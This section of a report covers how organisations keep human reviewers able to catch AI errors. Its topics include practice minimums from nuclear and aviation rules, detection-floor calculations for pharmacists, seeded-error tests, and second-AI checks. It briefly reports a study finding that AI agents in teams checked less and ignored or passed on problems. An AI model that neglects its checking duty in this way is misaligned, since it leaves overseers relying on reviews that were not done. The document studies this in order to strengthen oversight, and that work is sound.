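### Rules on recent practice

Nuclear power and aviation already require a minimum amount of practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep active status. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before returning. At reactors that do not generate power, the minimum is four hours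 a quarter.

These shifts don't guarantee practice in handling failures, because the plant's automation normally works, but a separate training programme covers them. Operators practise some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for events they don't practise at the plant, and they take an operating test every year. In February, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to propose changes to its licensing rules by late April (NRC, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026), but the shift requirement was still in force in August.

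The rule for airline pilots is simpler. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the type of aircraft the pilot will fly or in an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot must then certify them as proficient, and can ask for more manoeuvres first.

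Three take-offs and landings involve little manual flying. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that pilots use automation for 90 percent of flight time. In January 2013, the FAA had urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. Three years later, the auditors found that the agency had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually and did not know whether its advice had changed anything.

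The audit also cited a 2010 study by the Flight Safety Foundation that scored pilots' manual flying on a five-point scale, where 4 met the FAA's standard. Average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. If these pilots met the 90-day rule, as working airline pilots must, the rule had not kept their manual skills up to standard. The FAA's records may have improved in the ten years since the audit, but its findings show two weaknesses of a practice minimum: the regulator has to record the practice, and the required amount may be too small.

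Gan and Gan suggest adapting three parts of the reactor rules for people who check automated work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the amount of practice according to how many errors people need to catch, rather than fixing a number of hours.

### Calculating a detection floor

Suppose the hospital decides that, if the AI fails, its pharmacists must still catch 80 percent of dangerous doses while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of safe ones. Gan and Gan's method converts these requirements into a test score in four steps.

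1. Convert the target to d′. The z value is 0.84 for 80 percent and −1.64 for 5 percent, so the required d′ is about 2.49.
2. Find the trained skill needed. The square of 2.49 is about 6.18. In Gan and Gan's example, people without special training contribute 0.25 of this, which leaves 5.93 for trained skill.
3. Test the pharmacists without the AI on prescriptions that include seeded errors, and calculate their trained skill in the same way.
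4. Add a reserve for the time before new training can help.

To calculate the reserve, suppose pharmacists lose 10 percent of their trained skill each month and new training first helps four months after the AI fails. Their skill must last through three monthly losses, which leave 0.9³, or 72.9 percent, of it. The hospital therefore needs to start with 1/0.729, or about 1.372, times the target, which raises the required trained skill from 5.93 to 8.14. Before the AI fails, pharmacists would have to catch about 89 percent of the errors on the test to be sure of still catching 80 percent three months later.

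The same method gives these results for other targets:

| Errors people must catch | False alarms allowed | Trained skill needed | With the reserve | Errors they must catch when the AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2.46 | 3.37 | 60% |
| 80% | 5% | 5.93 | 8.14 | 89% |
| 80% | 20% | 2.58 | 3.54 | 87% |
| 90% | 5% | 8.31 | 11.40 | 96% |
| 90% | 20% | 4.26 | 5.84 | 95% |

Accepting more false alarms reduces the skill required. If the pharmacy can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent during an outage, it needs less than half as much trained skill to catch 80 percent of dangerous doses. Pharmacists would then question 200 of every 1,000 safe prescriptions instead of 50. They could probably telephone that many doctors for a day or two, but not for months.

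The reserve depends heavily on the delay before training helps. If that delay were a year, the multiplier would be 3.19 instead of 1.372. The hospital needs a smaller reserve if it already has trainees who will qualify during the outage, if it can hire experienced pharmacists quickly, or if checking prescriptions by hand restores skill as the outage goes on.

The 10 percent monthly loss is hypothetical. A hospital could estimate its own rate by testing the same pharmacists repeatedly and recording how much unaided work and training they did between tests. A detection floor still has an advantage over a calculation based on expected costs, because the hospital doesn't need to know how often the AI will fail. Few organisations have seen enough rare failures to estimate how often they happen.

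### Testing people with seeded errors

A seeded test needs many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The hospital's pharmacists need a d′ of about 2.90 when the AI fails and 2.49 three months later, so one test of this size could barely distinguish the two. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 lowers the standard error to about 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. A hospital has plenty of safe prescriptions, and it can combine the results of several pharmacists.

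The same cases can show whether people use the AI well. Suppose d′ is 1.645 for the pharmacists alone and 2.5 for the AI alone. If the pharmacists' evidence is independent of the AI's and they use all of both, the squares should add up to 8.96, for a combined d′ of about 2.99. If the combined d′ is only 2.6, the AI is adding 4.05 to the squared d′ when it could add 6.25. The pharmacists may be deferring to the AI when they should not, or missing the same errors it misses. An AI that only passes or flags each prescription also gives them less information than one that provides a score, which could explain part of the shortfall. Repeating the AI's own test on recent prescriptions can reveal that it has become worse.

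Airports have long tested screeners by planting fake threats in their ordinary work. Software can add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then tell the screener whether they found it. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended combining many results before judging any one screener, and using a large, representative set of weapon images.

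Seeded errors may also reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that, in laboratory searches modelled on baggage screening, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback kept people from becoming too reluctant to report targets when these became rare again. This is good evidence for using seeded errors to keep people willing to object, but it doesn't show that seeded errors can rebuild lost knowledge.

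A weapon that exists only on an airport security screen cannot hurt anyone, but a planted prescription for ten times the safe dose could kill a patient if it left the pharmacy. The software would have to block it whatever the pharmacist decided, and the hospital would need to test that block regularly. Testing pharmacists on old prescriptions away from daily work is safer, but they would know they were taking a test and might try harder than usual.

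Gan and Gan also point out that seeded errors measure only how well people find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Pharmacists who find every planted overdose might still miss a dangerous combination of two new drugs.

### Keeping people engaged

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's did not help in the heart-sound trial. However, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that this and similar techniques made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice than showing them explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error the most, so employees might look for ways round them. Even if answering first doesn't improve the final decision, it provides a continuous record of how well people do without the AI.

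Another method is to give people some cases to handle without the AI. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants monitor an automated engine system during a simulated flight while doing other tasks. Some of them took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of the automation's failures than people who had only monitored it. This supports giving people a small share of manual work, at least to restore attention during a session. The experiment was too short to show whether such work preserves skill over years.

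The pharmacy should choose these cases at random. If pharmacists see only prescriptions on which the AI has low confidence, they lose practice with ordinary ones and never check the cases where it is confidently wrong. Random selection also lets the hospital compare pharmacists with the AI fairly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly suggests that systems accept "minor inefficiencies" by giving people some tasks purely to maintain their skills.

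Juniors need a different selection of tasks. The same paper proposes software that tracks each junior's progress and assigns tasks just beyond what they can already do. An AI agent would help at first, for example by providing a template, and gradually do less. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch the AI work. They report no trial of it, but it is consistent with the mathematics experiment in which students learned more from hints than from answers. A hospital that tried this would need to test its trainees without help to tell whether they still depended on the templates.

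An organisation could also increase human involvement when the AI has recently made errors. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, analysed two sets of AI agent records, one from coding sessions and one from tasks with competing objectives. They found that a model predicted errors better when it took earlier ones into account. The coding test was small, with 52 incidents in 78 sessions, and the researchers describe their incident labels as provisional.

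Yan and colleagues then simulated a supervisor who decides when to take over from the AI. Keeping a person in control throughout gave the highest and most consistent final quality, but at the highest cost. Leaving the AI in control gave the lowest and least consistent quality at the lowest cost, and switching between the two fell in between. These results depend on the assumptions that the human controller is more reliable than the AI and that the supervisor notices incidents promptly. Since reviewers often miss errors, an organisation should not rely on this method without another way to detect AI failures.

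### Santander's five gates

Some organisations may want a formula for deciding which jobs to automate. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose one from the AI research lab of the Spanish bank Santander, though it is not the bank's official policy. A job has to pass five gates in order:

| Gate | Requirement | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15% | Keep the human role |
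| Loss of unwritten knowledge | Risk below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Loss of resilience | Risk below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Regulatory exposure | Risk below 0.70 | AI does the work, a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | Risk below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |

A job that passes all five also needs a weighted average risk below 0.60, or a person has to supervise the AI. In the paper's examples, invoice entry passes all five and has an average of 0.10, so the bank could automate it. Senior software architects keep their role because their knowledge score is 0.80, and the people who respond first to technical failures keep theirs because their resilience score is 0.82.

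The protocol requires managers to record their reasons before they automate a job, and two managers who enter the same information get the same result. But the thresholds and weights come from a consensus among the lab's own experts, not from data on what happened after companies automated similar jobs. One example role, which needs five years' experience and expert judgement, scores 0.56 for loss of knowledge. It passes at a threshold of 0.70 but would fail at 0.55, and nobody has shown which threshold is better. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say a study of past decisions is under way but has no results yet. They acknowledge that a company could adjust the settings to justify cutting costs.

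One part of the resilience score seems backwards. A job gets a lower risk score, and so becomes easier to automate, if the person doing it currently detects new kinds of threat. This answer changes the resilience score by about 0.17, more than the 0.12 by which the technical-failure role exceeded the threshold. If the purpose is to preserve people's ability to notice what machines miss, detecting new threats should count in favour of keeping a person in the job.

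The protocol also includes a warning about "automation debt", which can build up when a company automates many steps of a process one at a time. The warning appears when automated steps account for at least 80 percent of the working time, unless the law requires a person at one of the remaining steps. In the paper's example, a loan process has five steps of equal length, and automating all five triggers the warning. If the law requires a person to supervise the decision to lend, the automated share is 80 percent, but the exception applies and there is no warning.

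That exception depends on why the person is there, not on their skill. A loan officer required by law would cancel the warning even if they approved every case unread, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, while an excellent officer whom the bank employed voluntarily at the same step would not. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that a legal requirement leaves the company with a defensible point from which to recover. That point may well be defensible in court, but the bank's ability to recover depends on the officer's skill. The protocol could fix this by cancelling the warning only if the person at that step had recently passed an unaided test.

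### What a minimum costs

Suppose the pharmacy handles 10,000 prescriptions a month. The AI gets about 1 percent of them wrong, while pharmacists working alone get about 5 percent wrong. Giving pharmacists a random tenth of the prescriptions would raise the number of errors from 100 to 140 a month. It would also take about 67 hours of their time, at four minutes per prescription.

The hospital could avoid most of the extra errors by letting the AI check each prescription after the pharmacist has decided. If the pharmacist and the AI rarely made the same mistake, they would disagree about roughly 60 prescriptions a month, which a second pharmacist could settle. The first pharmacist would still get the practice, and feedback as well. A minimum therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy much, but it takes time, and checking twice takes longer. The hospital might reasonably exclude urgent prescriptions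 from the minimum and let pharmacists practise those on a simulator instead.

A detection floor may cost less than requiring people to do a fixed share of the work, because an organisation whose people already pass the test does not have to do anything more. In Gan and Gan's numerical example, a floor of 50 percent adds nothing to the costs of organisations with the two weaker automated checkers, because their people would keep enough skill anyway. It adds about 15 percent to the costs of the organisation with the best checker, but that organisation has the lowest costs to begin with, so it can most easily afford the floor.

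### A second AI check

The obvious alternative to a human reviewer is another AI system. It doesn't get tired, and an organisation can test it on thousands of seeded errors at little cost. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

Suppose the first AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the second catches 90 percent of the errors it would not make itself but none of those it would. If they have no errors in common, 10 remain. If they share a third of the errors, 40 remain, as many as a human reviewer who catches 60 percent would leave. If they share two-thirds, 70 remain. The second AI therefore catches more errors than this reviewer only if the two systems share less than a third of the errors.

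Using models from different suppliers may not keep their errors separate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. These results are a good reason to measure the overlap, though they do not show how often one model would miss another's mistakes when asked to check them. Gan and Gan note that human reviewers can also share errors with an AI, for example if both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

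Adding AI agents can also reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026) found that agents working in teams on software and consulting tasks checked less than single agents, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, but group discussion and mutual criticism did not reliably help. A company that replaces human review with a second AI should therefore give that AI a specific duty to check, and test the whole team as well as each agent.

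A good enough second AI could replace a minimum whose only purpose is to catch errors, but not one meant to keep someone answerable.

### Audits, appeals and insurance

In a sampling audit, people examine a random selection of decisions after they take effect. This works well for finding common errors. If a fault affects 10 percent of decisions, an auditor who checks 50 a week and recognises the fault has a 99 percent chance of seeing it in the first week. If it affects 1 percent, the chance is about 39 percent in the first week and 87 percent within four weeks. An audit of this size could have exposed Michigan's false fraud findings almost immediately.

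Audits cannot prevent the individual errors they find, so they suit decisions that an organisation can reverse, such as refusing a loan, better than irreversible ones, such as giving a drug dose that could be fatal. Auditors also need the skill to recognise an error, so an audit is itself a small amount of human involvement. It may provide some of the practice that a minimum is meant to preserve, if the auditors reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's.

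Appeals can add information that neither the AI nor an auditor has, as appeals from Uber's drivers might have done, but only if people notice an error and complain. People also have little reason to appeal an error in their favour, so a bank that relied on appeals would hear about creditworthy applicants it refused but not about bad loans it approved.

Insurance, like strict liability, can compensate victims without any human review. An insurer could charge organisations less if their staff pass seeded tests, which would give them a reason to keep their staff skilled. But it could not set premiums from claims records alone, because these omit unnoticed errors.

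### Waiting or stopping

Sometimes the best fallback when an AI fails is to wait until it works again. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no reserve of human skill if it can safely delay decisions, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time. A bank could stop approving loans for two days and accept some lost business. A hospital could postpone some routine prescriptions or send them to another pharmacy, so that its pharmacists can focus on urgent ones.

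Stopping is especially useful when someone may be trying to get a harmful decision through. An attacker may need to succeed only once, so catching 80 percent of attempts is not enough. Gan and Gan calculate that catching 99 percent with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would require a trained skill of 15.5, nearly twice the level needed to catch 90 percent. Few organisations could keep their staff at that level for a rare emergency.

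But an organisation can stop only after it knows that something is wrong. Everyone can see when the AI goes down, but there is no such signal when it keeps approving prescriptions while missing more of the dangerous doses. A hospital that plans to stop instead of keeping skilled pharmacists still has to test the AI regularly on recent cases, and it needs people who can tell whether the test results are right.
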